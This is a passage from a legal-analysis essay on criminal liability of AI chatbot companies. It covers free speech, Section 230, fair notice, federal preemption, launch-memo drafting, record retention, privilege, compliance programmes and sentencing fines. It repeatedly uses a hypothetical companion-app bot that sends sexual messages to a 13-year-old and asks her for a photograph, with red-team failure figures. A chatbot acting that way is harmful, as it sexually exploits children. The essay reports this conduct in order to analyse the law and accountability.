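These arguments depend on the bot's output being somebody's speech. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway was not prepared at that stage to accept that it was. Goldman thinks this was plainly wrong, since speech means stringing words together, and that the judge should have asked who the speaker was. The consequences differ depending on the answer.

| Who supplied the words | Section 230 defence to a state charge | Free-speech defence |
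|---|---|---|
| The company | None, because there is no other content provider | The company's own right to speak |
| The user | Strong | The user's right to speak, which the company may be able to invoke |
| Nobody | Weak, because a content provider has to be a person or entity | Only the users' right to receive information |

Companies have the same free-speech rights as people, and an AI company could say that it expresses itself through its behaviour policy and training, much as an editor does through a magazine. This argument is persuasive for a reply that follows the policy, but harder to make for the request for a photograph. The company also wants to call that request a malfunction, and it can hardly claim to have expressed itself through a message it had tried to prevent.

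Treating the user as the speaker works best when the bot edits a poem or letter the user wrote. In the companion-app case, it would mean that a 13-year-old girl had solicited herself, which no court is likely to accept.

Even if nobody is speaking, the company can rely on its users' right to receive information, which courts recognise as a separate ground. The defendants in *Garcia* did this. Goldman suggests that it let them avoid saying who had published the words, so they could still deny being the publisher in, say, a defamation case. He was also uncomfortable with the argument because the listener was a boy who had allegedly become addicted to the material and used it to harm himself. Children have a right to receive much information, including factual answers about sex, but not material that the state may lawfully keep from them.

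MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, proposes the simpler rule that a company should be liable whenever a human who gave the same advice would be, and should have the same free-speech defences as that human. This would work fairly well for bad medical advice, where liability mostly depends on whether the advice was careless. It would work less well for crimes, because a human's guilt and free-speech defence can both depend on what that person intended.

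A Ninth Circuit ruling from August 2026 leaves a similar question open. According to Techdirt, the court held that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. Techdirt adds that the difficult part is working out which person.

xAI is already testing the free-speech argument against a Minnesota law. The law bans AI "nudification" tools, which generate realistic intimate body parts not shown in the original picture, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in July 2026, arguing that the ban restricts speech because of its content and covers too much. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that in September the court refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed, but the refusal is little evidence of whether its free-speech argument is right.

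### Fair notice and ambiguous statutes

A company can also argue that the offence did not clearly cover what it did. The Constitution requires criminal laws to give fair notice of what they prohibit, and under a related rule, lenity, courts should resolve serious ambiguity in the defendant's favour.

The Supreme Court applied this thinking to a new machine in *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). William McBoyle had arranged for someone to fly a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma, and prosecutors charged him under a law against moving stolen motor vehicles across state lines. The law covered any "self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails", which could literally include a plane. Although everyone knows that stealing a plane is wrong, the Court reversed his conviction because most people would understand the phrase to mean vehicles that travel on land. Congress later added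 aircraft to the law.

A company charged under Florida's harmful-communication offence could make the same kind of argument about the words "a pattern of communication". The prosecutor would answer that old laws often apply to new tools, and that a man who kills his neighbour with a drone is guilty of murder even if the legislature had never heard of drones. That is true, but the man chose his victim. With a chatbot, the court would also have to apply the law to a message that nobody decided to send.

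The first company to face such a charge could also argue that it could not have foreseen the court's reading of the law. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), South Carolina's courts had stretched a trespass law to convict two Black students who stayed at a lunch counter after being told to leave. The Supreme Court reversed the convictions because the students could not have foreseen that reading. A court that decides solicitation should cover the launch of a chatbot may likewise have to apply its reading only to later launches.

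These rules have limits. Federal courts use lenity only when a law is still ambiguous after they have tried the usual methods of interpretation. New York, like New Hampshire, replaces strict reading with a "fair import" rule, so its child-endangerment law is a better choice for a prosecutor. Requiring knowledge or recklessness also makes unfair surprise less likely, because it excludes people who had no idea of the danger.

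### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

State prosecutors also have to consider whether the federal government will preempt their states' AI laws. It had not done so by late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the main attempts of the past year were an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

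In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also calls for a legislative proposal that would override conflicting state laws, except those on "child safety protections". The section on the task force does not repeat that exception.

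The National Center on Sexual Exploitation warned in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI* that the order's child-safety exemption applies only to its legislative proposal. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Well, At Least the Anti-States’ Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws*, predicted that officials would leave child-safety laws alone anyway, because challenging them would look terrible and officials have too few staff to challenge everything. The Center's reading of the text is better, but Pfefferkorn's prediction looks reasonable so far. The Justice Department's best-known target was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state replaced in May before any court had ruled.

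In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, replied that the commission lacks the power to do this. Nothing reported about the statement suggests it targets child-protection offences.

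The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, would matter more if Congress enacted it. States could still enforce "generally applicable" laws that protect children, including bans on AI-generated child-abuse material. Ordinary solicitation and endangerment laws should therefore survive. New Hampshire's chatbot offence is less secure, because a law that names chatbots is arguably not generally applicable. The framework would also stop states from penalising developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". That would probably end Florida's attempt to treat OpenAI as an accomplice to a shooting, but it would not protect the companion-app company, because its own bot wrote the messages.

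Congress has considered several versions of an override:

- A House draft from June would have suspended state laws on developing AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.
- The same month, the White House offered to support federal online-safety laws in exchange for an override, as Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reported.
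- The KIDS Act, which the House passed by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June, would require chatbot providers to have reasonable policies on the sexual exploitation of minors. The law firm Pillsbury explains that states could keep laws that protect minors more strongly.
- A Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
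- The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most advanced models, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It expressly preserves protections for minors, and PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, adds that states could still apply their criminal laws to deployers and users.

In November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, proposed going further by preserving any state law that is more protective than the federal one. Her party takes control of the House in January, so Congress seems less likely to override state laws broadly than it did in the summer. Even the existing bill would allow most prosecutions for harm to children. A company that trains a model and offers it to the public might argue that a state's new chatbot offence regulates it as a developer, but it would have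 to explain why the exemption for protecting minors did not apply.

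## Recording alignment decisions

Free speech and Section 230 become relevant only when somebody faces a charge or a lawsuit. People write behaviour policies, test reports and launch approvals long before that, and a prosecutor deciding whether to bring a case will read them. These documents record alignment decisions, meaning choices about how a model should behave or what failure rate to accept. Even a good record of a reckless decision is still evidence of recklessness, but people who decided carefully can use a good record to show that they did, which is difficult to do from memory two years later.

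### A procedure for the record

No statute prescribes the steps below, but most of them correspond to something that prosecutors, juries or sentencing judges have to assess.

1. State the decision and the alternatives. "Launch approved" is too short. The record should say which users will get the product and with which safeguards, and list the options the company rejected, with the estimated cost of each. A jury cannot judge whether the risk was justified without knowing what a safer choice would have cost.
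2. Report every test with its design and its denominator. "No failures found" means little after 50 conversations, because a bot that fails nearly 6% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting through all 50. After 1,000 clean conversations, the equivalent failure rate is 0.3%. The report should also say how old the simulated children were, how hard the testers pushed the bot, and how many failures there were of each kind.
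3. Separate tolerated failures from permitted outputs. A tolerated failure is a reply that the policy forbids but that the company knows will sometimes get through. A permitted output is one the policy allows, so training may reward it. Allowing a reply is much closer to wanting it. Meta's standards blurred this difference by permitting replies while describing them as not necessarily ideal.
4. Name the person who may accept the risk. That person needs the power to stop the launch and has to read the test results before signing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 rules for severe risks, divided the work: an advisory group recommended safeguards, company leaders could approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversaw the decisions. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its safety rulebook was outdated, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models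 Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), but the division of roles is still a useful example.
5. Answer staff objections in writing. The reply should deal with the reason for the objection and say what, if anything, will change. A reply that says only "noted" proves that the manager received the warning and gives no reason for rejecting it.
6. Set a date and a threshold for review. Launch tests describe a product that the public has not used yet. The team should decide in advance which number will make it act, because people who choose the number later are tempted to choose one they have not reached.
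7. Check that public claims match the record. Someone who has read the test report should also read the advertising, the app-store listing and any letter to a regulator.

Some managers will dislike naming an approver because it gives investigators an obvious person to question. But if nine people approve a launch and none has read the whole test report, investigators may question all nine, and the company still has nobody who can explain the decision. It would be unfair to name a safety lead who can write warnings but cannot stop a launch.

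### Two launch memos

Suppose the company in the companion-app case had written a memo before launch. The table compares a poor memo with a sound one, both based on the same tests.

| Part of the memo | Poor memo | Sound memo |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | "We launch Monday." | Launch in three weeks, for adults only, with the filter on and a program that ends the chat when a user gives an age under 18. Rejected: launching without the filter, launching with the filter alone, and waiting three months for a retrained model |
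| Tests | "Red-teaming is done. A few edge cases with younger users." | 120 failures in 1,000 conversations designed to provoke the bot, with simulated users aged 13 to 17. Of these, 30 were explicit and 12 included a request for a sexual photograph. With the filter, 20 failures |
| Behaviour policy | Nothing | Sexual replies to minors remain forbidden. The example that accepts romantic talk with a minor is wrong, and reviewers will rescore the replies that relied on it |
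| Approval | "Everyone is on board." | The product head, who has read the test report and 20 transcripts |
| Objection | "Safety has concerns, but we can't slip again." | The safety lead asked for a delay. The product head agreed to three weeks, to build and test the age program, and explained why a longer delay would add little |
| Review | Nothing | After 30 days, or immediately if staff confirm five failures in 10,000 conversations with users who give an age under 18 |
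| Public claims | The app-store listing still says "safe for teens" | The listing says "adults only", and marketing has dropped the claim about teenagers |

The threshold of five is based on an estimate of about one failure in 10,000 real conversations with minors. Without safeguards, about 70 might fail. The filter would reduce that to about 12, and if the age program ends nine in ten of those chats in time, about one failure remains. If that estimate is right, five or more failures in 10,000 conversations would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so reaching the threshold would be a good reason to think the estimate was wrong.

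The poor memo hurts the company even though it contains no numbers. It proves that its writer knew about a problem with younger users, that the safety team objected, and that the schedule mattered. It does not prove that the product head had seen the figure of 120, so the prosecutor would need the safety lead's testimony or an email with the test report attached. But the memo doesn't help the defence, because "a few edge cases" looks like carelessness or an attempt to mislead when the failure rate was 12%.

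The sound memo proves much more about what the product head knew, including the 12 requests for a photograph, but it also proves that the company had changed the product because of what it learned. A prosecutor alleging recklessness would have to argue that the small remaining risk was unjustifiable and that accepting it was a gross departure from sensible behaviour. That would be hard even if a child later got past both safeguards.

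Suppose the product head completes every part of the sound memo but decides to launch without the filter because it would reduce use of the app by 4%. The memo would be the best document in the prosecutor's case, because it shows a specific danger, a safeguard that worked, the small drop in use it would have caused, and the signature of the person who rejected it. Better drafting cannot fix that, but the procedure might still do some good, because a manager who has to write down that reason and sign it may decide to keep the filter.

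A company also has to follow its memo. If the product head signs the sound memo and the team then leaves the filter off, the memo shows that the company knew it needed the filter. In *Hilton*, an instruction that nobody enforced was a poor defence for the hotel company.

### Whether to write risks down

Lawyers often tell clients, with good reason, to be careful about what they write. Few of the offences that might fit a chatbot punish negligence, so a prosecutor usually has to prove a more culpable state of mind, such as knowledge, and a test report can supply that proof. A careful company also tends to produce more of these reports than a careless one, because it runs more tests, and a jury will see the most alarming of them. People who recommend writing everything down sometimes understate this risk.

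But even if nothing is written down, the testers can still tell a jury what they told the product head. Without a written record, the defence loses routine evidence, such as the options the team considered and its reasons for choosing one.

A faulty ignition switch in some of General Motors' small cars could cut the engine and disable the airbags, and the company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, reported in 2014 that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. GM had also told staff in a 2008 presentation to avoid words such as "defect". In 2015 the company agreed to pay $900 million to resolve criminal charges over hiding the problem from its regulator and customers. The missing notes did not protect GM, and they probably made it harder for engineers in one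 department to learn what another had found. However, no GM employee was charged, so the lack of notes may have protected individuals.

Wilful blindness fits a manager who suspects that the bot behaves badly with children and cancels the test, or tells the testers not to send the results. It does not fit a person who fails to take notes, because that person already knows what the notes would say. A manager who never thought of testing is careless rather than wilfully blind.

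Sentencing rules are stricter. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025) defines someone as "willfully ignorant" if they did not investigate despite knowing of circumstances that would lead a reasonable person to do so, even if they took no deliberate steps to avoid the truth. This definition does not determine whether a company is guilty, but it can increase a convicted company's fine.

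Just Security warns that developers who actively suppress internal warnings may expose themselves to criminal liability. It says the best protection is a demonstrable commitment to assessing risks and improving safety. That is good advice for a company that intends to act on what it finds. A company that would launch regardless of test results probably faces less legal risk if it keeps fewer documents, but there is no reason for the law to make that strategy easy.

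An engineer can act on an accurate record such as "The bot asked for a sexual photograph in 12 of 1,000 tests." "This thing is a predator" is less useful to engineers and more useful to a prosecutor. A company can legitimately ask staff to be precise, but it can't legitimately ask them, as GM did, to replace a clear word with a vague one.

### What legal privilege protects

Some companies try to avoid the dilemma by involving a lawyer. Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a drug company's lawyers sent managers a questionnaire about suspicious payments to foreign officials. The Supreme Court held that the privilege could cover the answers, even though many of the managers were not top executives.

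The Court also held that the privilege protects communications, not the facts in them. If the product head emails the company's lawyer to ask whether the launch would be legal, the company can withhold that email. A prosecutor can still find out how many tests failed by questioning the testers or obtaining the report they wrote to help engineers fix the bot.

Copying a lawyer into an email does not make it privileged. When a message has both a business purpose and a legal one, courts generally ask which was primary. Federal appeals courts disagree about how to apply that test, and the Supreme Court dismissed a case on the question in 2023 without deciding it. A launch memo is mainly a business document, so it makes sense to put the facts and the decision in the memo and requests for legal advice in a separate document.

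Keeping everything privileged would also be self-defeating. A company that tells a jury it relied on its lawyer's advice usually has to disclose that advice, so it cannot show the jury the careful parts and hide the rest. The privilege also belongs to the company, so its board can waive it to cooperate with prosecutors even if the product head objects. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that a bankrupt company's trustee can also waive the privilege, which is relevant to Character Technologies now that it is in bankruptcy.

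Under the crime-fraud exception, attorney-client privilege does not cover communications that a client uses to commit or hide a crime or fraud, even if the lawyer is unaware of the plan. A product head's question about whether last month's launch was illegal is privileged, but a question about how to word a letter so that a regulator never learns about the test results probably is not. If the prosecution shows good reason to suspect such a purpose, a judge can read the documents privately before deciding whether the exception applies.

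In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., applied this exception to some of Meta's communications with its lawyers, who had allegedly advised researchers to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers. Meta said these were ordinary legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any research. Whichever side is right, a company should not ask its lawyers to edit a test report.

### Keeping and deleting records

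Companies can lawfully delete old records on a routine schedule. Deleting old conversations protects users' privacy, which is especially important when the users are children. But deleting records because of an investigation is legally risky.

The best-known case on this is *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. In October 2001, as federal regulators began to ask about Enron, people at Andersen repeatedly reminded staff to follow its document policy, and staff shredded large quantities of paper. A jury convicted the firm of corruptly persuading its employees to destroy documents. Andersen had lost most of its business by the time the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. The Court ruled that the judge's instructions had wrongly let the jury convict without finding that anyone was conscious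 of doing wrong or that the shredding was linked to a particular official proceeding.

Destroying records can still be a crime despite the Court's ruling, which interpreted an older statute. Section 1519 of title 18, which Congress added in 2002, makes it a crime to knowingly destroy, alter or falsify a record with the intent to obstruct a federal investigation. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. The investigation need not have started, because the section also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" one. State laws on evidence tampering can apply to state investigations.

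Suppose the companion-app company automatically deletes conversations after 30 days. Doing so before anyone complains is not obstruction. If the girl's parents write on 3 March to say that they have contacted the FBI, and the product head shortens the period to seven days on 4 March, a prosecutor has strong evidence of intent. If the product head merely forgets to pause the deletion, section 1519 probably does not apply. But the company may still face sanctions in a civil case, where the duty to preserve evidence begins once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. A federal judge can tell the jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company, but only if it meant to deprive the other side of them.

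Altering a memo can be as serious as destroying it. If the company finds an error, it should add a dated correction and leave the original unchanged. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) raises the offence level for obstruction by the same amount whether the offender destroyed a substantial number of records or selected one especially probative record, so the product head would not gain much leniency by deleting only the safety lead's email.

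Besides emails, a chatbot company should save the conversation, the model version, the system instructions and the filter settings, because experts may need all of them to work out why the bot wrote what it did. It should also keep old versions of its policies, since a subpoena like Florida's to OpenAI can cover the date of every change.

Preserving records can conflict with users' privacy. In 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and OpenAI objected on behalf of its users. A company can reduce this problem by acting early and keeping only the relevant accounts. Staff should not copy a sexual photograph of a child into an ordinary case file, because federal law has special rules for reporting such images and, since 2024, has required companies to preserve what they report for a year.

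### How prosecutors assess a compliance programme

A compliance programme is a company's system for preventing and detecting crimes by its own people. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells federal prosecutors to ask whether the programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. Prosecutors consider the programme both at the time of the offence and when they decide on charges, so later improvements count too. *AI and Corporate Compliance* (Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar, March 2026) still bases its advice to companies on this guidance.

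The 2024 version added questions about AI. Prosecutors should ask, among other things:

- how the company assesses AI's effect on its ability to comply with criminal law;
- how it limits unintended consequences and reduces the risk of deliberate or reckless misuse, including by insiders;
- whether controls check that the system is reliable and that people use it only for its intended purposes;
- what standard of human decision-making the company compares it with;
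- who is accountable for its use, and how the company trains its staff.

The guidance expressly includes AI in a company's "commercial business", which would cover the companion-app company, since it sells little besides AI. Most of these questions, though, seem aimed at companies that use AI in their work, such as a bank that screens payments.

That company would do reasonably well on design, because it had a behaviour policy, a red team and a safety lead, but badly on authority, because the safety lead could not stop the launch. The guidance also covers whether people with approval authority know what misconduct to look for and when to raise concerns, which the person who approved the romantic example apparently did not.

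Prosecutors should also ask whether a company bases its reviews on a "snapshot" or on continuous data from its operations, and whether it learns from the mistakes of others in its industry. After the *Garcia* lawsuit and the reports about Meta, a companion-app company could hardly say that the industry had no warning about sexual conversations with minors. Letting staff report problems anonymously and protecting them from retaliation count in a company's favour.

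In the passage most helpful to AI companies, the guidance allows prosecutors to credit a programme that concentrates on the greatest risks "even if it fails to prevent an infraction". Every chatbot will sometimes fail, so no AI company could meet a standard of perfection. But the guidance only advises federal prosecutors. It does not give companies a defence or bind a state attorney general.

### What a programme is worth at sentencing

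The federal Sentencing Guidelines, which judges consult but do not have to follow, assign a numerical value to an effective programme. The court starts with a base fine that reflects the seriousness of the offence and multiplies it according to a culpability score.

These fine rules cover only some offences, including fraud and transferring obscene material to a minor under section 1470. They do not cover enticement, producing child-abuse images, obstruction, or offences involving obscene images under section 1466A, which a primer by the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) places with the child-pornography offences. Judges set fines for the excluded offences under the general sentencing statutes, although the Guidelines' rules on restitution and probation still apply.

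Suppose the moderator reports the girl's conversation, the product head leaves the bot running, and a jury convicts the company under section 1470. The offence starts at level 10, and adding five levels for knowing distribution to a minor and two for using a computer brings it to 17. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raises the base fine at that level from $450,000 to $600,000 for offences committed from 1 November 2026. If the company gained more than that from the offence, the base fine would be higher.

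The culpability score starts at 5. Assume the company has 600 employees and no criminal record, and did not cooperate with investigators. The product head runs a major part of the business and so counts as high-level personnel, which adds three points.

| | No effective programme | Effective programme, with full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 5 | 5 |
| High-level manager took part, 200 or more employees | +3 | +3 |
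| Effective programme | 0 | −3 |
| Culpability score | 8 | 5 |
| Multipliers | 1.6 to 3.2 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Fine range before any statutory limit | $960,000 to $1.92 million | $600,000 to $1.2 million |

The programme's apparent saving of at least $360,000 may not be real. The statutory maximum for an organisation is normally $500,000 per felony count, or twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is more. Both ranges start above $500,000, so on a single count the Guidelines would normally recommend $500,000 either way. Four counts would raise the limit to $2 million, and the full ranges would apply if the offence level stayed at 17.

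The company would also struggle to earn the credit. It normally loses the three points if high-level personnel took part in the offence, condoned it or were wilfully ignorant of it. It can keep them only if all of the following are true:

- the people who run the programme report directly to the board or one of its committees;
- the programme discovered the offence before outsiders did or were likely to;
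- the company promptly reported it to the authorities;
- nobody who runs the programme was involved.

In this example, the moderator found the problem but the company told no one outside, so it would lose the credit.

The credit does little for a company whose senior manager overruled a good system, but it helps more when a junior employee ignored one. If the moderator, who has little discretion, had read the girl's messages and let the bot continue without telling anyone, the score would be 5 without an effective programme and 2 with one. A score of 2 gives a range of $240,000 to $480,000, which is below the statutory limit.

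Hiding the evidence would increase the fine because obstruction adds three points. The score would rise from 8 to 11, and the fine range would become $1.2 million to $2.4 million before any limit. Full cooperation and accepting responsibility subtract two points, and a prompt voluntary report can subtract five.

Very few companies receive the credit for an effective programme. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022) counted 11 among the 4,946 organisations that courts had sentenced since fiscal year 1992, and 89.6% had no programme. Programmes may still be useful, because a company with a good one may commit fewer crimes or persuade prosecutors not to charge it, and neither would appear in sentencing data. For a large AI company, avoiding the charge is probably worth far more than a discount on the fine.

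### Published behaviour policies and safety cases

Some developers publish policies on how their models should behave. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024, and Anthropic released the current version of its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Both prohibit models from ever producing child sexual abuse material. Neither document is law, and an output that violates it is not by itself an offence by the company.

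A published rule is evidence that a forbidden output was not the company's purpose, at least if the company trains its models on the rule and enforces it. The rule is also a public statement about the product. If a company publishes a ban on romantic role-play with teenagers but allows it in its private scoring guide, the guide is better evidence of what the company wanted, and the difference could support a claim that the company deceived consumers.

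OpenAI has said that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic warns in its constitution that training may not work as intended. These admissions make it harder to argue that the companies promised perfection. A prosecutor could use them to show that the companies knew models fail, but such general warnings are weaker evidence of recklessness than a memo reporting 120 failures.

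Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. Meta's examples about children passed several internal approvals, and the company withdrew them only after journalists asked about them. If the companion-app company had published its romantic example, somebody would probably have complained within a day. But a company that knows the public will read its policy may publish general principles and keep the difficult examples private, although those examples may affect training more.

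OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a stronger legal basis. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can seek civil penalties if they violate the framework or make misleading statements about it. But OpenAI's framework concerns catastrophic and systemic risks, so a bot that sends sexual messages to one child would almost certainly fall outside it, however serious the harm.

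In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Of these documents, a safety case is most like the sound launch memo, because it connects a decision to test results and the assumptions behind them. That also makes it more demanding, because the company has to keep those assumptions true. If the safety case for a companion app assumes that a filter is on, and a manager later turns the filter off to increase usage, the company has already explained in writing why that is dangerous.

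A weakness of safety cases is that their writers set out to show that something is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed serious dangers. An AI company could make the same mistake if it asked its launch team to write the safety case and its safety team only to sign it. In the companion-app case, the safety case should have included the safety lead's request for a delay and the evidence for it.
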